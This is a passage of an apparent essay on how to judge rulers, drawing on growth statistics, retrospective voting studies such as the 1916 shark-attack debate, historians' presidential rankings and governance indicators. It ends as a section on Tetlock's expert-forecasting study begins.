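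More years in office make it only somewhat easier to separate a leader's skill from luck. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Paul Biya of Cameroon were in power for about two-thirds of the years for which Easterly and Pennings had data on their countries. That was long enough for much of the noise to cancel out, but it left few years under other leaders to show how those countries normally grow. Noise is still the main obstacle. In simulations where yearly noise was 1 point instead of 5, 40% of leaders stood out.

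A score whose range includes zero can still be useful. In the worked example, there is about an 80% chance that the leader's true effect was positive. That doesn't prove the leader's skill, but someone choosing between this leader and an unknown rival might reasonably prefer the leader. Voters who expect anything like another 4 points a year, however, are making a mistake and mostly rewarding luck.

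### Whether autocrats matter more

The three studies only partly agree on whether good and bad leaders affect growth more in autocracies. A larger effect seems plausible because autocrats face fewer constraints. Some writers go further and argue that foreign donors should support repressive rulers who deliver growth. The table shows how much a leader one standard deviation above average adds to yearly growth.

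| Study | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | 2.1 points | No effect detected |
| Berry and Fowler | About 2 points (P = 0.053) | No effect detected |
| Easterly and Pennings | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |

The studies disagree partly because they classify countries differently. Jones and Olken classified each country by its institutions in the year before the leader died. Berry and Fowler separated countries that were always autocratic from those that had switched into or out of autocracy, and found clear effects in the countries that had switched as well (P = 0.006). Easterly and Pennings put both kinds into one group, and the difference between their two estimates could easily be due to chance.

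They also found that yearly noise in growth was almost twice as large in autocracies, at 5.0 percentage points against 2.6. By their figures, leaders account for about 13% of the variance of growth in democracies but only 7% in autocracies. This may be why an earlier draft, *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings 2017), challenged the idea that leaders matter more in autocracies. An autocrat's effect may be larger in percentage points but harder to see. Given these figures and no information about other leaders, an autocrat's five-year growth record would have to differ from the average by about 9 points to stand out, compared with about 4 points for a democratic leader's.

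Who governs a democracy may matter even when studies find no effect, because all these methods compare only the leaders a country actually had. If elections reliably produce competent leaders, those leaders will look much the same in the data, even though replacing one with a random citizen could be disastrous. Jones and Olken favour another explanation, that parties and legislatures constrain what leaders can do. In their data, effects were strongest among autocrats who ruled without either. The two explanations have different implications for choosing rulers, but growth figures alone can't show which is right.

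The case for backing growth-friendly autocrats is weaker because donors would need to know which autocrats are good for growth, and the data rarely show that. Rizio and Skali (2020) studied growth under autocrats from 1858 to 2010 and found that autocrats with above-average growth were only about as common as chance would predict.

### Democratic presidents and good luck

Grouping leaders reduces the noise, but it doesn't show whether they caused the growth. In *Presidents and the US Economy*, Blinder and Watson (2016) compared growth under Democratic and Republican presidents over 16 terms, from Harry Truman's second to Barack Obama's first. They counted the first quarter of each term towards the previous president. The economy grew by 4.33% a year under Democrats and 2.54% under Republicans, a gap of 1.79 percentage points. Of 49 quarters in recession, 41 came under Republicans.

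The gap in growth between Democratic and Republican terms is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample. There are 11,440 ways to label seven of the 16 terms Democratic and nine Republican, and only 146 of them, or 1.3%, produce a gap at least this large in either direction. This shows that growth was correlated with the president's party, but not that the presidents caused the difference.

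Blinder and Watson tested several explanations for the growth gap. Under Democrats, oil shocks were smaller, productivity grew faster, and military spending surged during the Korean War. In the main analysis of the full period, productivity explained 0.38 percentage points of the gap, oil 0.36 and defence spending 0.13. Depending on the method, these factors explained up to 56% of the gap. For the years since 1963, oil, productivity and growth in Europe explained up to 69% of a smaller gap. Democrats didn't inherit stronger economies, and control of Congress didn't account for the gap. Neither did government budgets or interest rates, which if anything were slightly more favourable to growth under Republicans.

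Blinder and Watson describe the factors that explain 56% of the gap as possible blends of good luck and good policy. A president's foreign policy can help cause an oil shock, for example, and many policies may affect productivity. The rest of the gap could also be luck that they didn't measure, so the 56% figure doesn't separate luck from skill. Much of the gap appeared in the first year of a term, when a new president has had little time to change anything. Someone who votes Democratic because of this record is betting that a pattern from 16 terms will continue, although nobody has fully explained it and much of the explained part depends on things presidents barely control.

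## Voters, and officials who claim credit and shift blame

Elections are the most common system for scoring rulers. Many voters judge the people in office by how things have gone under them, which is called retrospective voting. Economists with decades of data can rarely separate a leader's skill from luck, so it would be surprising if voters could. Researchers have therefore asked whether voters can at least ignore events that their leaders obviously didn't cause.

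### Oil, soybeans and the vote

In *Are Voters Rational?*, Wolfers (2002) studied elections for US governors. Voters passed a simple test of rationality by comparing their state's economy with the nation's instead of just asking whether times were good. But voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when oil prices rose and remove them when prices fell, although governors don't control the price of oil. In *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, Leigh and Wolfers (2002) describe the reverse pattern in the manufacturing states of the rust belt, where expensive oil causes recessions and incumbents lose.

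In *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, Ebeid and Rodden judge voters more favorably. They found only a weak link between the economy and governors' vote shares in states that depend on farming or natural resources, perhaps because voters there know that weather and commodity prices drive local incomes. This is hard to reconcile with Wolfers's findings on oil states. But Berry and Fowler found little evidence that governors affect income or employment in any state, so voters are probably mostly wrong to reward or punish governors for the state economy.

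The stakes are higher in Latin America, where booms and busts are larger. Carlos Andrés Pérez governed Venezuela during the oil boom of the 1970s and left office popular. He later won a second term by promising to bring the good years back, but oil prices were by then very low, and he was forced out after mass protests and two coup attempts. *Representation in Volatile Economies*, the draft introduction to a book by the political scientists Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco, opens with this story.

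In *Presidential success and the world economy*, Campello and Zucco (2016) tested whether such cases are typical. They combined commodity prices and US interest rates, neither of which a Latin American president controls, into an index of good economic times. In ten countries that export commodities and rely on foreign capital, the index predicted whether presidents won re-election. In *Do Brazilian voters distinguish merit from luck?*, published by Good Authority, Campello reports that the index also explains about 65% of the monthly variation in Brazilian presidents' popularity between 1987 and 2013. Adding Brazil's own growth, employment, inflation and exchange rate barely improved the fit.

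The 65% is less solid than it sounds. Commodity prices and interest rates move slowly, so 26 years of monthly figures contain only a few booms and busts, and anything else that rose and fell with them would fit well too. The model did pass one real test, though, when Dilma Rousseff was re-elected in 2014 as Campello and Zucco had forecast early that year, after a campaign in which two rivals had each led the polls.

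Carlin and Hellwig (2019), in *The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success*, object that Campello and Zucco keep each country in one category for three decades, although its policies and exports changed a great deal in that time. In their own analysis, the more the government intervened in the economy, the more responsible voters held presidents for it. If they are right, voters do adjust for how much control a president has. This rule is sensible but crude, since a president who runs the oil company still doesn't set the oil price.

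### The 1916 shark attacks

The most famous evidence against voters as judges of rulers concerns shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2002, and again in a 2016 book, that the attacks cost President Woodrow Wilson votes there that November. They compared the four Jersey Shore counties with the rest of the state, adjusting for Wilson's 1912 vote share, and found that his vote fell by about 3 percentage points in the Shore counties.

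Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, challenged the finding. They collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and estimated that an attack cost the president's party 0.5 points in the county where it happened, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then reran the New Jersey analysis with 396 combinations of reasonable choices, such as which counties to count as affected. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91% of them and not statistically significant in 74%.

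In their last and most damaging test, they made a similar comparison of coastal and inland counties in 593 state elections with no recent fatal shark attack. The gap was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32% of these elections and statistically significant in 27%, when a sound method should find a significant gap in about 5%. Coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to sharks.

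Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed sharks generally sway elections. The 1916 attacks emptied the resorts in high season, with vacancy rates of 75%, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. Few other attacks had such consequences. Achen and Bartels also defended their choices with local history. They had left out Essex County, for example, because its Democratic boss had fought Wilson in 1912, which made that year's vote a poor baseline there. Fowler and Hall's alternatives did not account for such facts and fitted the data worse.

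These are good answers to the first two criticisms. Achen and Bartels respond to the 593 comparisons by saying that everyone knows coastal counties differ, and that other influences on elections don't rule out an effect of sharks. That is true, but if coastal counties often swing by 3 points for other reasons, a 3-point swing in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks caused it. Fowler and Hall's 32% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of a false alarm, because their comparisons lacked the local adjustments that made the New Jersey analysis more precise. But the chance was probably still well above the 1% that the original analysis implied.

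The two sides also disagree about individual towns. Achen and Bartels found a drop of almost 13 points in the beach towns of one county, compared with towns just inland. Fowler and Hall found that this drop shrank to under 6 points once they restored a town that Achen and Bartels had wrongly left out, and vanished when they included all four counties. Achen and Bartels answer that the corrected data rest on a misreading of how the Shore ran its elections in 1916, and that the effect returns once this is fixed. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) later examined the attacks' effect on tourism and the vote.

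Achen and Bartels's broader claim doesn't depend on the New Jersey case. They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters usually punished the president's party for them, though by varying amounts. Fowler and Hall didn't test that result.

### When punishing bad luck makes sense

Voters may be rational even if droughts or hurricanes do affect how they vote. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, point out that a disaster can reveal how good an official is. A hurricane isn't the mayor's fault, but the state of the flood defences may be, and nobody sees how good they are until the storm comes.

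Suppose that two-thirds of mayors are competent, that only half of their challengers would be, and that voters learn from a hurricane whether their mayor is competent. Without a hurricane, voters sensibly re-elect every mayor. After a hurricane, they re-elect only the competent two-thirds. A researcher would find that hurricanes cut the re-election rate from 100% to 67%, although no voter blamed a mayor for the weather. If voters thought challengers were usually better, a hurricane would instead help incumbents by letting the competent ones prove themselves.

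The same reasoning could explain the oil states if hard times reveal more about a governor than good times do. Election results alone can't show whether they do. A researcher would also need to know what voters believed beforehand and how a governor's ability affects the damage. This makes it harder to prove that voters are irrational, but also hard to test the defence that they are rational. Fowler and Hall make a similar complaint about Achen and Bartels, who fault voters for reacting to sharks and also for not reacting to the 1918 influenza.

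### Claiming credit

So far the voters have been judging events for themselves. In practice, officials work hard to tell them whom to thank.

Most Americans have little idea how much federal money reaches their district or who obtained it. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012), in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, found that messages claiming credit for spending raised support for a legislator more than other nonpartisan messages did. They also found that people responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money claimed in them. A member of Congress who has won $10 million for the district might therefore gain more support by announcing ten small grants than one large one.

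People may care about the amount of a grant but lack the context to judge it. Gerber, Patashnik and Tucker (2022) note that someone who reads about a $500,000 grant for the fire department usually doesn't know what other towns got. According to *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), legislators' accomplishments also often fail to win them support at home, even though social media now lets members of Congress reach constituents without going through the press.

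Officials can also win votes for things they didn't do. Cruz and Schneider (2016) studied KALAHI, an aid programme in the Philippines that paid for small local projects and gave mayors no say over which municipalities took part. Having a project raised a mayor's chance of re-election from 59% to 71%, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. In an earlier household survey, residents credited mayors with initiating 39% of the projects, though they had initiated none. Mayors visited the sites more often and put up huge billboards announcing the funding.

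The municipalities in KALAHI differed from others, so some of the 12-point gap might have another cause. But mayors gained even where the money hadn't arrived, which rules out gratitude for finished projects and fits the credit-claiming explanation well. It is unclear how far this generalizes. Dreher, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on aid and elections has measured how people say they will vote or whether leaders stay in office, and that evidence on actual vote shares is scarce.

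A sanitation campaign in Bangladesh provides a cleaner test, because its benefits were assigned at random. Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak followed the campaign in about 100 villages in *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?* (2015). Some villages received subsidies for latrines, some received only information, and others received nothing. Local politicians had no part in the choice, but they began spending more time in the villages that got the programme, and people there thought better of them.

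Within the subsidy villages, open lotteries decided which households got vouchers. Winners gave their leader no more credit than losers did, presumably because they had seen that luck decided who won. The researchers later told some recipients that charities had run the programme with outside money, and the extra credit disappeared. So the villagers were willing to judge their leaders fairly once they knew who was responsible.

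Informing voters doesn't always work so well. In survey experiments in *Representation in Volatile Economies*, telling Latin Americans about outside influences on the economy changed only the views of politically sophisticated people, and only slightly. Officials can also counteract the information. Cruz, Keefer and Labonne, in *Buying Informed Voters*, found that Filipinos who learned about the development funds available to their town became less supportive of the mayor, because they now knew what the mayor could have been doing. When the researchers spread similar information before real elections, and the candidates knew about it, mayors bought more votes in the places that received it.

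### Avoiding blame

Politicians may care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so an official who wants to stay in office will often give up credit to escape blame. Christopher Hood sorted the methods of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can change how people see the harm, change who is formally responsible, or choose policies that leave them few decisions to be blamed for.

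A minister who delegates a decision to an independent agency can criticize the agency if the decision turns out badly. Parties can also share responsibility for a decision. When every party signs an unpopular pension cut, voters have no other party to switch to. Blaming a predecessor, or an outsider such as a foreign bank, changes how people see the harm and requires no new institutions. The accusation may also be true, as it sometimes was when Latin American presidents blamed world markets. Voters' party loyalties help officials shift blame. Brown (2010), in *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?*, found that partisanship shapes whether people hold the governor or the president responsible for economic conditions.

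The closing of American military bases shows how delegation works. By the 1980s the Pentagon wanted to shut many bases it no longer needed, but each one provided jobs in somebody's district, and Congress had prevented any major closure for about a decade. In 1988 Congress passed a law that let a commission choose which bases to close. The commission named 86, and Congress could stop the closures only by rejecting the entire list. Members could campaign for their local base, lose, and tell voters truthfully that they had fought for it. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer describes the arrangement in *Closing Military Bases (Finally)* (1995).

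The commission probably led to better policy, since it closed bases that Congress had kept open for electoral reasons. But it also made members' records less informative. A voter in a town that lost its base would see that their representative had opposed the closure, but might not notice that the representative had voted for the law that made it possible.

### What a noisy vote can still do

Defenders of retrospective voting can accept most of this evidence. As with the growth scores, even a noisy result can help a voter choose between a leader and an unknown rival.

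Easterly and Pennings's figures for democracies allow a rough estimate of how well voters could select leaders by economic growth. They put the standard deviation of leader effects at 1.04 percentage points of growth a year and that of yearly noise at 2.6 points, which falls to 1.3 points when the noise is averaged over a four-year term. Suppose voters remove every leader whose growth over the term was below the country's usual rate. They would remove about 79% of leaders who are one standard deviation worse than average and about 95% of those who are two standard deviations worse, but also 21% of those who are one standard deviation better. The leaders they kept would, on average, be about 0.5 points a year better than the average leader. These estimates may overstate how well voters can select leaders, because the other two studies of leaders and growth detected no leader effect in democracies,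 and real voters don't know the usual rate so exactly.

The other part of the defence is that a leader who expects to be judged has a reason to govern well, even if the verdict depends partly on luck. On the same figures, an average leader who finds a way to add half a point to yearly growth raises the chance of re-election from 50% to 65%. If yearly noise were 5 points, as it might be in a country that depends on copper or oil, the same improvement would raise it only to 58%. The leader might then gain more from visiting building sites, putting up billboards or falsifying the growth figures.

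This is why Campello and Zucco doubt that retrospective voting does much good in Latin America. They expect informing voters to help little, and prefer rules that make governments save during booms and spend during busts. If such rules steadied the economy, growth would reflect the president's performance more and the price of soybeans less, and voters could keep judging presidents as they do now.

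## Historians' rankings of presidents and prime ministers

Historians have some advantages over voters as judges of rulers. They can read rulers' papers, wait decades for the consequences, and weigh wars, laws and appointments as well as economic growth. Arthur Schlesinger Sr. first asked his colleagues to rate American presidents in 1948, and rankings from such surveys now circulate widely in classrooms and newspapers.

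### How the surveys work

Three surveys dominate in the United States. The broadcaster C-SPAN has run one after changes of administration since 2000, and C-SPAN (2021) gives the latest results. Siena College in New York State has run another since 1982, and *American Presidents* (Siena College Research Institute, 2022) gives its latest results. The third is the Presidential Greatness Project, run by the political scientists Rottinghaus and Vaughn and reported in *Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey* (2024). The main series on British prime ministers comes from the University of Leeds, and *Theresa May joint worst post-war prime minister, say historians and politics professors* (Theakston and Gill, 2021) reports its fourth edition.

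| Survey | Latest edition | Raters | What they score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SPAN | 2021 | 142 historians and other observers of the presidency | Ten qualities, from 1 to 10 |
| Siena | 2022 | 141 historians and political scientists | 20 categories, from 1 to 5 |
| Presidential Greatness Project | 2024 | 154 scholars, mostly political scientists | Overall greatness, from 0 to 100 |
| Leeds | 2021 | 93 academics at 44 universities | Success in office, from 0 to 10 |

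C-SPAN and Siena give all their categories equal weight, which is not quite neutral. One of C-SPAN's ten categories, "performance in context", is a judgement of the president overall. Public Seminar (2026) argues that averaging it with the other nine counts the same opinions twice. In the 2017 survey, the nine specific scores accounted for about 98.5% of the variation in the overall one. Using the overall score alone would change the rank of about two-thirds of the presidents in the 2021 list, mostly by one or two places, though Nixon and Carter would each fall four. The 98.5% may also mean that historians form a general opinion of a president first and then fill in the categories to match, in which case the ten scores contain little more information than one.

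Siena's categories include luck, which counts as much as integrity. Washington ranks first for luck, and William Henry Harrison, who died after a month in office, ranks last. Siena therefore counts luck toward a leader's score, which the researchers who studied leaders and growth tried to avoid.

### Why reputations change

The top and bottom of these lists hardly change. Siena's raters have chosen the same top five in all seven surveys, and Lincoln has led every C-SPAN survey. Siena College Research Institute's *2022 Survey of U.S. Presidents* (2023) shows that reputations in between can change a great deal.

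| | 1982 | 1990 | 1994 | 2002 | 2010 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses Grant | 36 | 37 | 38 | 35 | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| Dwight Eisenhower | 11 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Woodrow Wilson | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Andrew Jackson | 13 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| Presidents ranked | 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 |

New documents probably improved Eisenhower's reputation. Historians had a low opinion of him when he left office, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Were the Best and Worst Presidents Ever*, and many thought he had let his staff do the work. In *The Hidden-Hand Presidency* (1982), the political scientist Fred Greenstein used newly opened papers to argue that Eisenhower had directed policy closely while hiding his part in it. Eisenhower's Siena rank for executive ability rose from 13th in 1982 to 5th in 2022.

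Wilson's fall seems to have more to do with values. Historians have long known that his administration segregated federal offices, but they now hold it against him more. Since 2000 he has dropped 17 places in C-SPAN's category for pursuing equal justice, the largest fall of any president. Grant, who sent troops against the Ku Klux Klan, has risen 12 places, the largest gain. But Edna Greene Medford, a historian who advises C-SPAN, thinks her colleagues still discount racial injustice, because slaveholders remain at or near the top.

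Siena's separate categories help explain what changed for Jackson and Grant. Jackson, who forced Native American nations off their land, ranked 4th for willingness to take risks in both 1982 and 2022, and slipped only from 4th to 5th for party leadership. But his rank for integrity fell from 20th to 37th. Historians still see him as a forceful politician but think worse of what he did with his power. Grant ranked last for executive appointments in 1982 and was still 38th in 2022, so historians still fault him for his corrupt appointees. But he rose from 35th to 17th for domestic accomplishments. Both new values and new research contributed to that rise, as historians have rewritten the history of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War in which he governed.

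Some changes are harder to justify. Over the same 40 years, Grant rose from 36th to 24th for intelligence, while Wilson fell from 2nd to 8th and Jackson from 19th to 32nd. Raters who change their overall opinion of a president probably adjust their other ratings to match. It seems unlikely that historians learned enough about all three men's intelligence in that time to explain the changes.

Later events also change rankings. In the 2016 Leeds survey, held soon after Britain voted to leave the European Union, academics put David Cameron third from bottom among 13 post-war prime ministers. The University of Leeds' *Britain's post-war prime ministers ranked by politics experts* reports that nearly 90% of the academics named the referendum as his greatest failure. Kevin Theakston, who runs the survey, told The Independent that future historians might take a different view depending on how Brexit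 worked out. But Cameron had to decide without knowing how it would work out, and hindsight bias makes it hard for historians to set aside what they know.

Ranks are relative, so a leader can move up or down because of someone else. Cameron's low score lifted Gordon Brown by a place. The historian Douglas Brinkley, another of C-SPAN's advisers, thinks that Donald Trump's 2021 impeachment reminded raters of earlier ones and lowered Nixon, and maybe Clinton, by a few places. University of Houston (2024) reports that recent Democratic presidents rose in the Presidential Greatness Project's first survey after Trump's first term, although none of them had done anything new as president.

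### The raters' politics

The academics who rate presidents lean left. The 2024 Presidential Greatness Project had 95 Democrats, 15 Republicans and 44 independents or others, according to Rottinghaus and Vaughn. The conservative media organization PragerU responded to this kind of imbalance with its own survey in December 2025. Its 155 participants included historians, law professors and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Washington Times, 2025).

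The table compares the ranks from the two surveys, with the Project's Democrats and Republicans shown separately.

| President | Project, all raters | Project, Democrats | Project, Republicans | PragerU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Franklin Roosevelt | 2 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Obama | 7 | 6 | 15 | 38 |
| Reagan | 16 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Coolidge | 34 | 34 | 24 | 4 |
| Buchanan | 44 | 44 | 45 | 41 |

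Party clearly affects ratings of recent presidents. If the Project's Democratic and Republican raters had equal weight as groups, Reagan and Obama would tie at about 69.6 points out of 100, instead of nine places apart, and Buchanan would replace Trump in last place. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on the ratings of 15 Republicans.

But party can't explain all of PragerU's results. The Project's Republicans ranked Franklin Roosevelt 3rd, close to where their Democratic colleagues put him, while PragerU's raters ranked him 20th. Academic training may explain some of the gap, or Republicans who study the presidency may differ from other Republicans. The instructions differed too. In its *Presidential Rankings Survey*, PragerU asked raters to consider adherence to the Constitution, national prosperity, sound foreign policy and the difficulty of the times, and many conservatives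 think that Roosevelt's New Deal exceeded the government's constitutional powers.

Siena's director, Don Levy, answers the charge of bias by pointing out that Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, both Republicans, are in the top five and Eisenhower is sixth (Siena College Research Institute). This reply is weak because the parties have changed greatly since Lincoln's time. Raters disagree mostly about presidents they remember, and the public is divided about them too. In a November 2026 poll of 2,000 adults, 28% ranked Trump first among the four presidents since 2001 and 52% ranked him last (Mesa, 2026, *Americans rank best recent presidents*).

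### What predicts a high rank

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that six facts about presidents accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in their rankings. Presidents rank higher if they served longer, led the country through more years of war, were war heroes before taking office, seem intellectually brilliant to their biographers, or were assassinated. They rank lower if their presidency had scandals.

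In the Presidential Greatness Project's 2024 list, the top nine presidents all served more than four years, and the bottom ten had all served four years or less. This could be because voters re-elect good presidents, because presidents need time to achieve anything, or because historians remember the ones who served longer.

The effect of war on rankings is more troubling, because it may give presidents who care about their place in history a reason to prefer fighting a war to preventing one. The economists David Henderson and Zachary Gochenour found in 2013 that presidents tend to rank higher if a larger share of Americans died in war under them. Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, the top two, led the country through its two deadliest wars. Wars may reveal a president's ability, but a president who quietly prevents one doesn't get that opportunity and may not get much credit either.

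### Lee Kuan Yew and the choice of yardstick

Historians could in principle settle whether Eisenhower ran his own administration by reading his papers, but they can't use documents to settle how much weight racial justice deserves relative to skill in passing laws. The American Conservative complains that C-SPAN's criteria leave out whether presidents made the country freer. Adding freedom to the criteria wouldn't settle how much it should count.

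Historians' judgment of Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, depends heavily on how they weigh economic growth and low corruption against political freedom. Income per person rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $12,000 in 1990, and a powerful investigation bureau made the government one of the least corrupt in the world. Lee's government also restricted the press and imprisoned opponents without trial. One of them, the former member of parliament Chia Thye Poh, spent 23 years in detention.

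We can compare Lee with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister from 1947 to 1964. Nehru's India had competitive elections and a fairly free press, though it detained some people without trial. Income per person grew by only about 2% a year, and getting a business licence often required a bribe. The scores below are made up, but a fair-minded person might give similar ones.

| | Growth | Civil liberty | Freedom from corruption | Total with weights 40/20/40 | Total with weights 20/60/20 |
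|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Nehru | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Using the same scores, Lee is well ahead under the first set of weights and Nehru is ahead under the second. If growth and corruption have equal weight, the two men tie when civil liberty gets half of the total. Raising civil liberty's weight from 45% to 55% therefore moves the lead from Lee to Nehru.

Better data wouldn't remove this disagreement. It could show that Lee deserved less credit for growth, since growth records are noisy and a port city is easier to enrich than a subcontinent. But people who agreed on every fact could still weigh growth differently against Lee's treatment of his opponents. Others would refuse to weigh the two at all, because they believe no amount of growth can make up for imprisoning a man for 23 years without a trial.

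### Composite governance indicators

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are the best-known attempt to score whole governments. They cover more than 200 countries and territories and combine dozens of surveys and expert assessments into six scores: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption. The Bank doesn't combine the six into an overall score, so readers have to decide which matter more. Singapore, for example, can score near the top for effectiveness and control of corruption but much lower for voice and accountability.

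Critics have mostly attacked how the Bank calculates each score. The method gives more weight to sources that agree with one another, on the assumption that agreement indicates accuracy. But experts who read the same newspapers and one another's reports may agree because they share the same mistakes. Goldman's example of a disciple who repeats his master's opinion illustrates the problem, since under the Bank's method the disciple's agreement would make the master look more reliable.

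Most of the sources also record perceptions, which outcomes can influence. The political scientists Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in 2007 that business people rate a government as more effective when the economy has recently grown. If so, a score for good government partly measures growth, and a ruler who happened to benefit from an oil boom would seem to have improved the civil service. Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack questioned in 2010 whether the six scores measure six different things, because the scores rise and fall together so closely.

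Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who created the indicators, replied to several critics in 2007 with Massimo Mastruzzi. They argued that shared errors and the influence of recent growth were small, and pointed out that they publish a margin of error with every score. The margins are a strength, and presidential rankings would be better with them, although a margin of error doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. The margins are often so wide that countries ranked next to each other can't be told apart, but people who quote the scores tend to leave the margins out.

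### The disagreement objection

If reasonable people can't agree on who has governed well, they probably can't agree on who should have more power. Philosophers call this the disagreement objection to epistocracy. Even if some citizens are more competent than others, any test of competence will be controversial, and those who fail it can reasonably say that somebody else's standard has shut them out. Pilot exams don't raise this objection because people agree about what makes a good pilot.

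*Political Meritocracy and Democracy* (Landa and Pevnick, 2025) describes two replies from defenders of rule by the competent. The first is that people disagree about every way of distributing power, including majority rule, which permanent minorities may find unfair. This is true, but majority rule at least doesn't require anyone to accept that they are a worse judge than their neighbours. The second is that some signs of merit are relatively uncontroversial, such as a record of strong performance in office. The comparison of Lee with Nehru counts against this. One proposed system, modelled partly on Singapore and China, would promote officials based on their superiors' assessment of their performance, for instance at developing the economy. The people at the top would choose the standard used to assess that performance.

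In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick answer the objection differently. They argue that a well-designed representative democracy is already a kind of epistocracy, since a few elected people make the decisions, and that it can make those people unusually competent without everyone first agreeing on who is competent.

They argue, first, that holding office gives people reasons to make better decisions. A legislator's vote is far more likely to change a policy than an ordinary citizen's vote in a referendum, so the legislator has more reason to study the question. Legislators also want to be re-elected, which gives them a reason to use their influence for the public rather than themselves. These incentives would work even if all citizens were equally able to begin with. Second, voters keep the officials who seem to do well and replace the others, so mistakes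 should become rarer and less serious over many elections. People will still disagree about who should rule, but the losers can try again at the next election, so they are not permanently subject to a class of rulers whose superiority they reject.

Both parts depend on voters being able to recognize bad results. Landa and Pevnick think this is much easier than choosing policies, because a voter can notice that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it. They are right about that, but oil-state voters who punish their governor for a fall in the oil price have noticed a bad result and blamed the wrong person. Landa and Pevnick accept that outcomes depend partly on luck and on other people, and they say they are describing what good institutions could achieve, which many existing democracies don't. The answer is therefore better at explaining why nobody needs a competence exam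 than at showing that elections find competent rulers.

It also replaces a permanent standard with one that voters can revise, which seems to be its main advantage. Voters can care most about growth in one decade and civil liberty in the next, and no official has to declare which priority is correct.

### A core that everyone accepts

Landa and Pevnick expect voters to enforce only "a floor standard of welfare". Perhaps rulers can be compared by a similarly modest standard, a short list of disasters that nobody wants, such as famine and war. People who disagree about Lee and Nehru still agree that mass starvation is terrible.

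Famine is the best candidate. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because a government that faces elections and critical newspapers can't ignore one. If he is right, governments can usually prevent famines, and a bad harvest is a poor excuse for one. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people from 1959 to 1961, which is a failure under any plausible choice of weights.

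War is less straightforward. Lincoln could have avoided the Civil War, at least for a time, by letting the slave states leave, but hardly any historians think he should have. A rule against starting unjust wars would be more sensible, but people would still disagree about which wars are unjust, because most governments that start a war say it is just.

Judging rulers by deaths still leaves open which deaths to count. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out in 1989 that India had avoided famine since independence, but that its ordinary death rate was much higher than China's. They estimated that this difference caused more deaths in India about every eight years than the entire Chinese famine. If only famine counts, Mao fails and every Indian government passes, but India's record looks much worse if all early deaths are included.

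Agreed disasters also don't help rank most rulers, because most never preside over one. Neither Lee nor Nehru had a famine like China's, so this test doesn't show which of them ruled better. It is more useful for ruling people out, because people who disagree about the best president can still agree on some they wouldn't want again. Democrats, Republicans and PragerU's raters all put Buchanan, who did little to stop the country from sliding into civil war, near the bottom.

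## Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts

Forecasts of specific events are easier to judge than a ruler's whole performance, because people who can't agree on whether Lee or Nehru ruled better can usually agree on whether a party won an election or a country tested a nuclear weapon. The experts who advise rulers make such forecasts all the time. In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts to put numbers on their forecasts. He collected them until 2003 and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

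### What the experts had to do

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. A typical participant had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. The study had no prize or public ranking. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he had to promise wary professionals anonymity before they would take part.

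Most questions offered three possible outcomes. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely each one seemed. They might judge whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Most forecasts looked one to five years ahead, and the experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields.

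Writers give different figures for the number of forecasts Tetlock collected. Dan Gardner and Tetlock give some 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), while Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007) gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts every probability the experts gave, and the smaller one every question they answered. At three probabilities per question, 82,361 would cover about 27,450 questions, and a few questions with only two outcomes would bring the total to about 28,000. The average expert answered nearly 100 questions.

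### Better than chance, worse than a simple rule

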